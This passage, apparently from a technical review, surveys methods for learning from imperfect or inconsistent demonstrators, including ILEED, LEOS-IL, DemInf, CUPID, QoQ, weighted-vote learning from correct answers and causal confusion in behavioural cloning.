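This weight is the model's current estimate of the probability that the action came from skill rather than a random guess. If the policy assigns a 10% probability to scanning at once partway through training, the weight is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.025) = 0.78 when the strong doctor does it and 0.02/(0.02 + 0.2) = 0.09 when the weak doctor does. ILEED therefore learns much more from an unusual choice when a good demonstrator makes it, whereas low-temperature sampling suppresses rare choices whoever makes them. If every ρ is fixed at 1, all the weights are 1 and ILEED becomes ordinary behavioural cloning.

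### When ILEED can find the best policy

An explanation can fit the data well and still be wrong. The two doctors would behave the same way if the best policy ordered the blood test only 92.5% of the time, the strong doctor followed it perfectly, and the weak doctor's ρ were 0.22 instead of 0.2. Both explanations predict exactly the same actions, so we could not tell which is correct from any amount of data from this one situation.

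Each doctor has a single embedding that applies in every situation, so data from other situations can reveal when an explanation inflates everyone's expertise in one situation. For example, if three situations have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a doctor's score in the third must equal the sum of their scores in the first two. Inflating the scores in just one situation will usually break this equality.

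Beliaev and colleagues prove that only the best policy fits perfectly if two conditions hold. Every situation's embedding must be a weighted sum of other situations' embeddings, and no wrong rescaling of the expertise levels can satisfy the resulting equations for every demonstrator at once. More demonstrators add more equations, so a wrong rescaling is less likely to satisfy them all. The proof also assumes that the learner knows the true embeddings, that every demonstrator can reach every situation, and that mistakes are random guesses.

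### How well ILEED works

Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. The settings appear to be 16 tests in simple grid worlds and seven with a simulated robot arm. In the rounded results of the published tables, ILEED ranks first alone in 13 settings, ties for first in eight and ranks lower in two.

ILEED helped most when good demonstrators were scarce. In a grid world with moving obstacles, one simulated demonstrator followed a trained policy 99% of the time and nine acted almost entirely at random. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.18 for behavioural cloning.

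The robot task used recordings of six people steering an arm to put a square nut on a rod. Averaged over seven mixtures of better and worse operators, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time and a strong version of behavioural cloning 61.6%. With only the two best operators' recordings, ILEED succeeded 72.7% of the time and behavioural cloning 66.0%. Both reached 78% with all 300 recordings, so the weaker operators' recordings were still useful.

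For chess endgames, ILEED estimated the skill of five groups of Lichess players without access to their ratings. It put the groups in the right order, although the estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

All those experiments gave each demonstrator a single skill level, because letting it vary by situation hadn't improved the results. Only one experiment tested whether ILEED can learn which demonstrators are skilled in which situations. It joined three grid worlds in a row and used three simulated demonstrators, each an expert in a different one. Outside their speciality, they only sometimes followed the trained policy and otherwise acted at random.

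| Followed the trained policy outside their speciality | Best demonstrator | Behavioural cloning | ILEED, one skill level per person | ILEED, no demonstrator identities | Full ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 20% of the time | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Always | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

When the demonstrators were real specialists, ILEED did far better than any of them, but only when it used the demonstrators' identities and let each one's skill vary with the situation. A model trained by behavioral cloning can also surpass specialists, but only if they mostly demonstrate the cases they know, and here all three supplied equal amounts of data on every case. However, the demonstrators' errors were random by design, as ILEED assumes.

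### Mistakes that are not random

People's mistakes usually have a pattern. Suppose that in the same four-action situation, two doctors always scan at once and a third always orders the blood test. Judging by this situation alone, ILEED can explain their choices in three main ways:

- Scanning is best, and the third doctor guesses. The first two doctors' choices have probability 1 and the third's has probability 1/4, so the total log-probability for one case each is log(1/4) = −1.39.
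- The blood test is best, and the first two doctors guess. The total is 2 log(1/4) = −2.77.
- All three are experts, and the best policy scans two thirds of the time. The total is 2 log(2/3) + log(1/3) = −1.91.

The first explanation fits best, so the model learns to scan and gives the third doctor an expertise of zero. It would do the same if scanning were a bad habit the first two doctors shared, or if the two options were equally good. The third doctor always makes the same choice, yet the model treats those choices as random guesses. Evidence of the doctor's skill elsewhere could raise the estimate, but the model cannot represent someone who is consistently different.

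Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, drop the assumption of random guessing. Their method, LEOS-IL, treats each demonstrator's data as a mixture of actions from the best policy and actions from an unknown worse policy, which may have its own patterns. All demonstrators share these two policies and differ only in the proportions. Demonstrator i's skill, αᵢ, is the share of their actions that comes from the best policy.

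LEOS-IL trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each recorded action. Suppose two demonstrators supply equal amounts of data, with skills of 0.9 and 0.1. An action that only the best policy would take comes from the first demonstrator 90% of the time, and an action that only the worse policy would take comes from the second 90% of the time. A formula uses estimates of the skills to convert the classifier's predictions into the probability that each action was good. The method then re-estimates each person's skill as the share of their actions that look good, and it alternates between these two steps much as Dawid and Skene's method does. If both demonstrators had the same skill, every action would be equally likely to have come from either of them, and the classifier could not tell them apart.

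LEOS-IL also has the ambiguity of the two square roots, since swapping the good actions with the bad ones, and each skill α with 1 − α, fits the data just as well. To resolve it, a human expert checks the labels on five recorded actions, and if most are wrong, the method flips every label. In the simulated task where Pan and colleagues compared the two, one check did roughly as well as five. The expert therefore provides little more than one bit of information, namely which of two groups of actions is the good one.

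In a second stage, a simulated robot practises the task and is rewarded for actions the method rates as good, while the method keeps updating its scores. The table shows average rewards for six simulated demonstrators with skills from 0.1 to 0.9. *GAIL* is an older method that trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrators'. Here it had the advantage of being trained on only the good actions.

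| Simulated robot | Behavioural cloning | ILEED | GAIL, good actions only | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,342 | 1,428 | 5,660 | 6,085 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,318 | 1,526 | 9,278 | 8,751 |
| Swimmer | 21 | 17 | 294 | 305 |
| Walker2d | 308 | 440 | 3,703 | 3,959 |

Even when the six demonstrators' skills ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, LEOS-IL scored 5,932 on Ant, compared with 1,377 for ILEED. In that test it overestimated every demonstrator's skill, by about 0.1 on Ant, but still ranked the demonstrators correctly.

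Practice explains some of the advantage over ILEED, which learns only from the recordings. It can't explain all of it, because GAIL also practises and scored only 1,387 on Ant when it had to learn from good and bad actions together. A bigger concern is that none of the demonstrators were people. Pan and colleagues built each one by mixing actions from a fully trained program with actions from an early version of it. The data therefore matched the method's assumptions exactly, whereas six real people would probably not share one worse policy.

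The method also doesn't solve the problem of shared habits. If all demonstrators share a habit equally, knowing who performed the action doesn't help determine whether it was good, and the method's formula gives it a score of 0.5. A habit that is more common among the better demonstrators will look like part of their skill. The expert's few checks can't correct that, because they only determine whether to flip all the labels together.

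### Scoring recordings by how predictable they are

Robotics researchers often select whole demonstrations instead of rating demonstrators. This works without knowing who made each recording, and it can account for a skilled operator sometimes performing poorly. But it is hard to decide what makes a recording good.

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, propose a method called DemInf, which uses the *mutual information* between situations and actions. This measures how much knowing the situation S helps to predict the action A:

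$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

H(A) is the *entropy* of the actions, or how varied they are overall, and H(A|S) is how varied they remain once we know the situation. Suppose a robot uses four movements equally often, so H(A) is 2 bits. If the situation always determines the movement, H(A|S) is 0 and the mutual information, H(A) − H(A|S), is 2 bits. If each situation leaves two equally likely movements, H(A|S) is 1 bit and the mutual information falls to 1 bit. A robot that always made the same movement would be predictable, but its mutual information would be zero because H(A) would be zero. Including H(A) therefore keeps the measure from giving high scores to recordings in which the robot ignores its surroundings.

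DemInf estimates this from a few hundred recordings. It first compresses the camera images and the movements into short lists of numbers. For each recorded moment, it finds the distance to the kth most similar moment, comparing both situation and action. It then counts how many other moments lie within that distance by situation alone, and how many by action alone. When similar situations reliably go with similar actions, both counts are small and the moment gets a high score. DemInf averages the scores over each recording and discards the recordings with the lowest averages.

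The method averages scores across moments because essential moments can score badly. In the nut task, scores fell while the arm was grasping the nut, since it is hard to predict exactly when the gripper will close. Discarding individual low-scoring moments would have removed the grasp, the most important part of the task.

On the RoboMimic benchmark, which includes the nut task, Hejna and colleagues found that policies trained on DemInf's selections did 5–10% better. Results on physical robots were more mixed. When DemInf discarded half of the recordings of a robot putting a pen in a cup, the policy trained on the rest did much better than one trained on a random half, but slightly worse than one trained on everything. Half of all the pen recordings contained deliberate mistakes, but even these were apparently useful for training.

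Mutual information measures consistency, which overlaps with skill but isn't the same. Hejna and colleagues assume that every recording ends in success, and they warn that a long pause scores well because it is easy to predict. A habit that all the operators share would score well for the same reason.

The measure can also give skilled operators low scores. If an operator reacts to something the camera doesn't record, the actions look unpredictable. The doctor who scans patients who are coughing blood would score badly for this reason if the records omitted the symptom. Dropping such demonstrations may do little harm, since a policy trained on the same records couldn't have learned the rule anyway. But nobody could tell from the low score alone that the problem was a missing column in the data.

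### Scoring recordings by their effect on the robot

Another approach measures how each recording affects the trained policy. Removing recordings one at a time and retraining would take too long, so researchers use *influence functions*, which estimate how a model would change if one training example were weighted slightly more.

CUPID, the method that Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, introduce, estimates each demonstration's influence on whether the robot succeeds. The researchers train a policy by behavioural cloning, run it 25 to 100 times, and give each run τ a return R(τ) of +1 for success or −1 for failure. For a demonstration ξ and runs of T steps, the influence is

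$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

Here Ψₐ estimates how much the log-probability of the robot's action a′ in situation s′ would rise if the demonstrated action a in situation s were given extra weight. A demonstration's influence goes up when it makes the robot's actions in successful runs more likely, and down when it makes its actions in failed runs more likely. Suppose there are ten successes and ten failures, and one demonstration's sums, divided by T, are 1 for each success and 3 for each failure. Its influence is (10 × 1 − 10 × 3)/20 = −1, which makes it a candidate for removal.

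The formula follows from a standard result in reinforcement learning, but computing it for a large network requires approximations. The calculation also takes about as much computation as training the policy. CUPID scores each demonstration separately, so its scores don't reflect how demonstrations work in combination.

CUPID worked well on several physical tasks. In one, a robot had to pull a book off a shelf. It could pull horizontally if the book stood alone, but had to pull vertically if another book lay on top. In the recordings, a lone book usually appeared against a white background, and the cloned policy had apparently learned to pull horizontally whenever the background was white. It succeeded 44% of the time. CUPID traced the failures to the horizontal pulls in front of a white background, and after it removed half of the recordings, the success rate rose to 84%.

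Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, replace the trial runs with a small *validation set* of demonstrations that show the desired behaviour. Their method, QoQ, asks whether learning from a recorded action would also make the policy better at predicting the validation actions. It calculates the direction g in which each action would push the network's weights, scaled to length 1, and compares directions:

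$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a')\in D_{\text{val}}} g(s',a')\cdot g(s,a)$$

The score is 1 if the recorded action pushes the weights in exactly the same direction as some validation action, and 0 if the directions are unrelated. QoQ uses the best match instead of the average because a grasp in the validation set is little help in judging whether someone reached for an object well. It then averages the scores within each recording and keeps the highest-scoring recordings.

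Lee and colleagues tested QoQ on 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to move a drink can in simulation, with ten successful attempts as the validation set. A policy trained on QoQ's selection succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best alternative method. On a banana-grasping task with a physical robot, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%. They did not compare QoQ experimentally with DemInf or CUPID.

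Failed attempts are much easier to spot than bad habits within successful ones, so these figures don't show that QoQ can separate skill from idiosyncrasy. The method also depends on whoever supplies the validation set. If that person shares a habit with the other demonstrators, recordings that contain that habit will match the validation set well.

### When quality measures do worse than chance

Agia and colleagues report that selecting demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality sometimes produced worse policies than selecting them at random. Human judgments of quality were also unreliable, since removing the RoboMimic recordings with the worst quality labels lowered the success rate on two of the three tasks.

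Discarding poor recordings can make a policy worse, because they can still contain useful data. On the nut task, removing almost any recording hurt the policy, whereas on a simple lifting task, about 15% of the recordings were enough for the best performance. Hejna and colleagues had found that filtering helped on the nut task, but they trained a simpler kind of policy, and newer policies may cope better with recordings of uneven quality.

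The other reason is that quality measures can mistake a rare technique for a bad one. Agia and colleagues tested this with a robot that had to move a bin underneath a shelf. In 80 recordings, the operator slid the bin into place. In the other 40, the operator first picked it up and moved it in front of the shelf. For the test, the researchers changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The robot couldn't see this change.

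Policies trained on random subsets of these recordings always tried to slide the bin and failed every time. DemInf didn't help, because it rated demonstrations of picking up the bin lower for their more varied movements. CUPID linked the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on its selections succeeded 84–88% of the time. When CUPID was combined with an equally weighted quality measure, the resulting policies went back to sliding, although the same combination had produced the best policies on RoboMimic's mixed-quality recordings. Quality measures therefore seem most useful when a task demands precision and the recordings differ mainly in how cleanly people carried it out.

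The recordings that CUPID selected also helped a different policy, π₀, a large robot model pretrained on many tasks. Agia and colleagues found that π₀ did much better when fine-tuned on these recordings than on an unfiltered set. Broad pretraining had not prevented the model from learning a fragile technique from its new examples.

However, the comparison on the bin task gives CUPID an advantage, because CUPID used results from trials where the robot failed with the altered bin, while DemInf used only the original recordings. Both techniques worked in those recordings, and sliding was smoother. If the researchers had run their trials with the original bin, sliding would presumably have kept succeeding, and the results would have given CUPID little basis for favouring the rarer technique.

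## Learning what counts as correct instead of how the expert answers

The methods in the previous two sections are designed to distinguish better actions from worse ones. When the options are equally good, there is no such difference to find, but behavioural cloning is still trained to match how often each option appears in the demonstrations, and ILEED may treat the less common one as a random guess.

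Someone writing an answer has far more free choice than a doctor ordering tests. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that a maths question can have millions of valid solutions, which differ in approach, wording and even spacing, and that a model only has to produce one. They ask whether a model can learn to answer correctly without learning how the expert picks among the correct answers.

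### A simple expert or a simple rule

Joshi and colleagues treat a whole answer as a single action. In the simplest case, a *correctness rule* r assigns a reward r(x, y) of 1 if y is a correct answer to question x and 0 if it isn't. The training data contain one correct answer to each question, but the learning program, or *learner*, isn't given the true rule. A policy's *value* is its average reward on new questions, which here is its accuracy. The learner succeeds if its policy's value is within a small margin ε of the demonstrator's, even if its answers look very different.

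This requires an assumption that connects old questions to new ones. One can assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known, limited set of policies, Π. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the true rule belongs to a known, limited set of rules, R, and let the demonstrator choose among the correct answers in any way. In both cases, the amount of data needed depends on the logarithm of the size of the set. A neural network with N parameters of 32 bits each can represent at most 2³²ᴺ different rules, so the base-2 logarithm is at most 32N.

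When the demonstrator is optimal, meaning that every demonstrated answer is correct, assuming a small set of rules is weaker than assuming a small set of policies. Each policy defines a rule that accepts exactly the answers the policy sometimes gives, so there are no more rules than policies. One of these rules comes from the demonstrator's own policy and accepts only correct answers, so a learner that satisfies it also satisfies the true rule. Any method that works for small sets of rules therefore works for small sets of policies too.

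The rule for what counts as correct doesn't determine the expert's policy, because an expert can choose among correct answers in many ways. Suppose there are ten questions with three correct answers each. An expert might use any one, two or three of the correct answers to a question. That gives seven possibilities per question and about 282 million (7¹⁰) overall, even ignoring how often the expert uses each answer. If every answer to every question is correct, a learner needs no data to answer correctly. But Joshi and colleagues prove that if there are infinitely many questions, no amount of data is enough to reproduce an arbitrary expert's choices on new ones.

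### How likelihood training can fail

Joshi and colleagues use an example to show that behavioural cloning, which maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, can fail even with only two candidate rules.

In a simple example, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rules for which answers are correct. Under the first rule only 0 is correct, and under the second both answers are. The first rule is true, so the expert always answers 0, which fits both rules. The policies that maximise likelihood all answer 0 to every question in the training data, but some of them answer 1 to new questions because the second rule permits it. If the training data cover only a tiny share of the possible questions, a policy with a perfect training score can be wrong almost every time.

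The safe answer is 0, which is correct under both rules, and a real neural network trained only on 0s would almost certainly give it. The theorem shows only that some of the best-fitting policies fail. When likelihood training works in such a case, it works because of something other than the likelihood objective, such as the way neural networks tend to generalise.

One possible remedy is to allow only one policy per rule, which picks evenly among the answers the rule accepts. Joshi and colleagues prove that this can fail too. Suppose a question has 200 possible answers. The true rule accepts 101 of them, a false rule accepts 100, and A is the only answer both accept. The expert always gives A. The true rule's policy gives A with probability 1/101 and the false rule's policy with probability 1/100, so the false rule has the higher likelihood, even though its policy is right 1% of the time.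 More data would widen the gap. This happens because neither policy matches the expert's strong habit of giving A. A fully flexible policy would have copied that habit and been right every time.

### Voting with weights

A more direct approach is to keep a list of the rules that fit all the demonstrations so far and give the answer that most of them accept. If some answer satisfies every remaining rule, the learner gives it and is certain to be right. If no answer does, the next demonstration must eliminate at least one rule. The learner therefore makes at most |R| − 1 mistakes, where |R| is the number of rules. However, it can make nearly |R|/2 mistakes, so a million rules could lead to almost 500,000.

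Joshi and colleagues reduce this to log₂|R|, or about 20 for a million rules, by giving the rules weights. Every rule starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the learner does the following:

1. It gives the answer with the largest vote, which is the total weight of the rules that accept it.
2. It receives the expert's answer, but no information about whether its own answer was correct.
3. It sets the weight to zero for every rule that rejects the expert's answer.
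4. It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's.
5. It leaves the other weights alone.

For example, suppose there are four candidate rules for which of three tests suits each patient, and Rule 4 is the true one.

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts for Patient 1 | blood test | blood test, scan | blood test, ultrasound | scan |
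| Starting weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight after the doctor orders a scan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Accepts for Patient 2 | – | blood test | – | scan, ultrasound |
| Weight after the doctor orders an ultrasound | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For Patient 1, the blood test gets a vote of 3, the scan 2 and the ultrasound 1. The learner chooses the blood test, which is a mistake. The doctor orders the scan, which contradicts Rules 1 and 3. Rule 2 accepts both the blood test and the scan, so its weight stays at 1. Rule 4 accepts the scan but not the blood test, so its weight doubles.

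For Patient 2, the scan and the ultrasound get 2 votes each and the blood test gets 1. Without the doubling, all three would have tied. If the learner picks the scan and the doctor orders an ultrasound, which is equally good, Rule 2 is ruled out. Rule 4 accepts both tests, so it keeps its weight. Only the true rule is left, so the learner will make no more mistakes. It never had to predict which of the two good tests the doctor would prefer.

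The bound on mistakes depends on the total weight never rising. Let A be the total weight of the rules that accept the expert's answer but reject the learner's, and B the total weight of those that accept the learner's answer but reject the expert's. The learner chose the answer with the largest vote, so B is at least as large as A. Doubling adds A to the total, and setting weights to zero removes at least B. For Patient 1, A was 1 and B was 2, and the total fell from 4 to 3.

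The true rule accepts every demonstration, so its weight never drops to zero, and it doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ. This can't exceed the total weight, which started at |R|, so

$$2^M \le |R| \quad\text{and therefore}\quad M \le \log_2 |R|$$

With four rules, the learner makes at most two mistakes. It can work without feedback because it uses each surviving rule's weight to track how many mistakes it would have made if that rule were the true one.

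Joshi and colleagues run the learner once through the training data, save the version it used at each step, and answer each new question with one of these versions picked at random. With 1,024 rules, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, so after training on 1,000 randomly drawn questions, its expected error rate on new ones is at most 1%. This bound doesn't depend on how many possible answers or correct answers each question has.

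Umar Syed and Robert Schapire developed a similar method in 2007. Joshi and colleagues' version needs only one pass through the data, and its error falls faster when the demonstrator is optimal.

### When the expert makes mistakes

A single slip can ruin the method as described so far, because one wrong demonstration sets the true rule's weight to zero permanently. For imperfect experts, Joshi and colleagues use a gentler update. Rewards can now be any number from 0 to 1, and an answer's *shortfall* under a rule is the best possible reward minus the reward the answer gets. A rule's weight grows with the learner's shortfall under that rule and shrinks with the expert's, and a number γ between 0 and 1 controls how strongly. Over any series of questions,

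$$\text{learner's shortfall} \;\le\; (1+2\gamma)\times\text{expert's shortfall} \;+\; \frac{\log|R|}{\gamma}$$

Suppose an expert gets 500 of 10,000 questions wrong and there are 1,024 candidate rules. With γ = 0.1, the learner gets at most 1.2 × 500 + 10/0.1 = 700 wrong, an error rate of 7% compared with the expert's 5%. Imperfect experts also make learning slower. Doubling the data is enough to halve the gap between the learner and the expert if the expert is optimal, but halving it can take four times as much data if the expert is imperfect.

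The method therefore guarantees only that the learner will do almost as well as the expert. If doctors regularly fail to scan prostate cancer patients who need a scan, a rule that counts this omission as correct will fit the demonstrations better than the true rule. The learner doesn't need to copy the experts' choices among correct answers, but it cannot detect a bias they share.

The guarantee also assumes that the true rule is in the set. When no rule fits, Joshi and colleagues judge the learner by the rule that accepts the most demonstrations. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, object that such a rule may also accept many wrong answers. A rule that accepts everything, for instance, would fit all the demonstrations, and no answer would count as a mistake under it. Pour and colleagues instead count an answer as a mistake when it is actually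 wrong, and prove that even with three rules, the learner's excess mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of questions.

An example in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. The same question recurs, with possible answers A, B and C, and each of the three rules accepts a different pair of them. Which answers are correct depends on something the records omit. Two thirds of the time both A and B are correct, and one third of the time only C is. An expert who picks evenly between A and B when both are correct will give each of the three answers a third of the time. The demonstrations would look the same if the pair were A and C, or B and C. Someone who knew the pair would be wrong a third of the time, but a learner that can't tell which pair is right will be wrong 4/9 of the time on average across the three possibilities,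 however much data it has.

### The case for ordinary likelihood training

Behavioural cloning can still be a good method when its assumption holds. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied tasks with many steps, where theorists had long worried that one wrong action would lead a cloned policy into unfamiliar situations and cause further errors. In the standard analysis, the expected loss of reward could grow with the square of the number of steps.

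Foster and colleagues showed that training on log-probabilities, as most developers already do, has a much better guarantee. Suppose the expert's policy belongs to a known set Π and always takes the same action in the same situation. With n demonstrations, the cloned policy's shortfall compared with the expert, as a share of the largest possible total reward, is at most

$$\frac{8\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

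with probability 1 − δ, however many steps the task has. For 1,024 candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 8.5% with 95% probability.

If the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall can shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. But the size of this slower term depends on how much the expert's possible actions differ in value, and it is zero when the expert varies only between equally good actions. Such variation therefore does no harm to behavioural cloning, as long as the set Π contains a policy that chooses between those actions in the same proportions as the expert.

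In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that cloned policies did no worse on longer tasks. The experts were trained programs, though, and a neural network can probably represent their behaviour more easily than a person's habits. Joshi and colleagues argue that describing exactly how particular students write out maths solutions is much harder than describing what makes a solution correct.

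It is unclear which assumption is more realistic for language models. A pretrained model already predicts human writing well, so the policies close to it may include a good approximation of the expert. Joshi and colleagues leave open how much pretraining helps, and how developers could use it to build a suitable set of rules.

### More than one answer per question

A learner could also give several answers and let the user keep the best. Programmers often judge code-writing models this way, using *pass@k*, which counts a question as solved if any of the model's k answers is correct. Joshi and colleagues show that when the expert is optimal, giving k answers divides the number of demonstrations needed by roughly log k.

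Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that the benefit is greater when the expert is imperfect. With a single answer, the number of demonstrations needed to come within ε of the expert can grow as 1/ε². With two or more answers, it grows only as 1/ε, however bad the expert is, and is still divided by log k.

Their explanation uses a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong, that the expert answers correctly 52% of the time. A learner that can give only one answer needs thousands of demonstrations to find out which is more common, while a learner that can give two gives both.

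Chakraborty and Ma also consider a stricter test in which a single policy must do nearly as well as the expert under every rule in the set. A policy allowed two answers still needs far fewer demonstrations than a policy allowed one, but allowing more than two may not reduce the number further.

These results compare the learner's best answer with the expert's only answer, which favours the learner. They also require a way to identify the best of the k answers. A programmer can run tests on several programs, but a doctor can't give a patient two incompatible treatments and keep the better result. Chakraborty and Ma did not analyse what happens when this check makes errors.

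Another way to use multiple answers is to collect more correct answers to each training question. Hanneke and colleagues compare learners given one correct answer per question with learners given all of them, and find that the difference can be very large. In one of their examples, all the candidate rules but one accept A as an answer to every question, along with either B or C, depending on the question. The remaining rule always accepts both B and C and never accepts A.

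A learner that sees all the correct answers to just one question knows whether A is correct, and can then always answer A or always answer B. But suppose the expert never gives A. If the learner answers A to new questions, it will always be wrong if the exceptional rule is true. If it answers B or C, it may be wrong half the time under one of the other rules, because whether B or C is correct need not follow any pattern. No number of demonstrations can settle this. (Joshi and colleagues' bound does not apply because the set of rules is infinite.)

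A second expert might help. If one expert answers B and another answers C to the same question, only the exceptional rule fits. If both experts share a preference, however, the second answer adds nothing. Hanneke and colleagues' theorems don't cover two or three answers per question, but the example suggests that extra demonstrations of the same question are most useful when they come from experts with different habits. One correction could also be more useful than any number of demonstrations, since being told whether A is right for a single question would show which rule is correct.

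Even when one answer per question is enough to learn from, it can take many more demonstrations than complete lists of correct answers would. Hanneke and colleagues show that if questions have up to ℓ correct answers, the number of demonstrations needed for an error rate of ε can grow as 1/εˡ, compared with roughly 1/ε for complete lists. With three correct answers, halving the error rate could take eight times as many demonstrations, compared with about twice as many for complete lists. This is the worst case, and some sets of rules are much easier to learn.

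### Obstacles in practice

The weighted vote is far from usable for training language models. A developer must first supply a set of rules that contains the true one. The program must then store a weight for each rule, and even a tiny network with ten 32-bit parameters could represent up to 2³²⁰ rules, which is far too many to store. For each question, it must also search all possible answers for the one with the largest vote. Joshi and colleagues hope that simpler approximations will work, but they did not test any.

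*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) extends the method to rules with continuous parameters, such as how much a person values different qualities in a film. For many families of such rules, the learner's total shortfall is at most proportional to the number of parameters, however many questions it answers. The computation required can still grow exponentially with the number of parameters, though it is manageable when only one parameter is unknown.

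Dewasurendra tested that case on ten users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. In each of 256 rounds, the program recommended one of ten films and was then shown which one the user had rated highest. The program's total shortfall averaged 3.53, compared with 7.74 for a rival method and 14.82 for the users' own top-rated films. So the program can do better than its demonstrators, even though the theory doesn't guarantee it. The likely reason, as with Goldberg's models of psychologists, is that a rule with one free parameter is too rigid to reproduce every quirk. However, the shortfalls came from a simple model of each user's taste, fitted to the same ratings. If a user loved a film for reasons the model couldn't represent, the test counted the high rating as the user's mistake.

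Like the weighted vote, some methods for training language models alternate between comparing the model with the expert and improving the model. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a language model much as GAIL trains a robot's policy, using a second model, the critic, that learns to tell the model's answers from the expert's. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) is similar, with a judge's score as the only reward. Neither method needs a list of candidate rules, but both reward answers for looking like the expert's. If the expert opens every answer with the same courtesy, the critic can use its absence to identify the model's answers, and the model will then learn the courtesy along with the skill.

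## Finding which cues the expert responded to

An expert responds to some features of a situation and ignores the rest, but a recording contains all of them. A learner can therefore predict the expert's actions accurately from something that had no influence on the expert. Language models make a similar mistake when they classify sentences by telltale words. The mistake can do more damage in a policy because its actions affect what it observes next, and the misleading pattern may then disappear.

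### The brake light

The usual name for this mistake is *causal confusion*, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). The paper gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, so it can predict braking from the light. Another learns from the same images with the dashboard covered, so it has to look for pedestrians. Both match the recordings well, but only the second drives well. The first fails to brake when it should because the light it relies on stays off until it brakes.

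Testing on recordings kept out of training doesn't reveal the problem, because the light and the brake go together there too. Hospital records could have the same problem. Patients need a kidney check before a contrast scan, so a doctor who has decided to scan may order the check first. A policy could learn to scan whenever the record shows a recent kidney check, without learning anything about clots.

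De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the input. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. Policies with this input needed many more demonstrations to match policies without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the added input made predictions of the expert's moves more accurate but lowered the policy's score.

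"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" also cites an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it collided almost twice as often (6.49 collisions against 3.38).

### Testing possible causes

To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues train a policy for every possible set of causes. Each of n variables may or may not have influenced the expert, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets. With three variables (whether there is a pedestrian ahead, the car's speed and the brake light), there are eight.

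A single network can represent all these policies. For each training example, the program picks a set at random, replaces the variables outside it with zeros, and tells the network which ones it has hidden:

$$\pi_G(X) = f\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big)$$

X is the list of variables, and G is a list of ones and zeros that marks which variables the policy may use. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. When G is (1, 1, 0), the policy uses the pedestrian and the speed but not the light.

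Several of these policies may fit the recordings equally well, so the next step is to test them. One way is to run policies that use different sets of variables and record the total score of each run. A linear regression then estimates how much each variable adds to the score. If runs with the pedestrian variable average 40 points higher than runs without it, and runs with the brake light variable average 30 points lower, the final policy uses the pedestrian and not the light. Another way is to find the situations where the policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do. For example, an expert driver who sees a lit brake light and an empty road would not brake.

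On the two simplest tasks, the trials identified the right variables within tens of runs. The trials also helped in all three video games, but the expert queries did not, probably because agreeing more with the expert doesn't always lead to a higher score.

The method needs variables that each describe one thing. For the games, de Haan and colleagues first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers that roughly met this requirement. They had also added the misleading variable themselves, whereas real recordings may contain many that nobody has identified.

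### Repeating the last action

One camera image doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, so developers often give a policy several recent images, but these also reveal what the expert was just doing. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action is wrong only when the driver sets off. In a recording of 100 actions, it would be right about 99% of the time, but on the road it would never move. They call this the *copycat problem*.

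Wen and colleagues tried to predict each action of six simulated robots from the previous nine. In every case, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error for the cloned policy was one-eighth as large as for the expert. One two-legged robot fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent.

The remedy splits the policy into two networks. An *encoder* turns the recent observations into a list of features, and a *decoder* uses the features to choose an action. A third network, the *adversary*, learns to predict the previous action from the features, while the encoder learns to make that prediction difficult.

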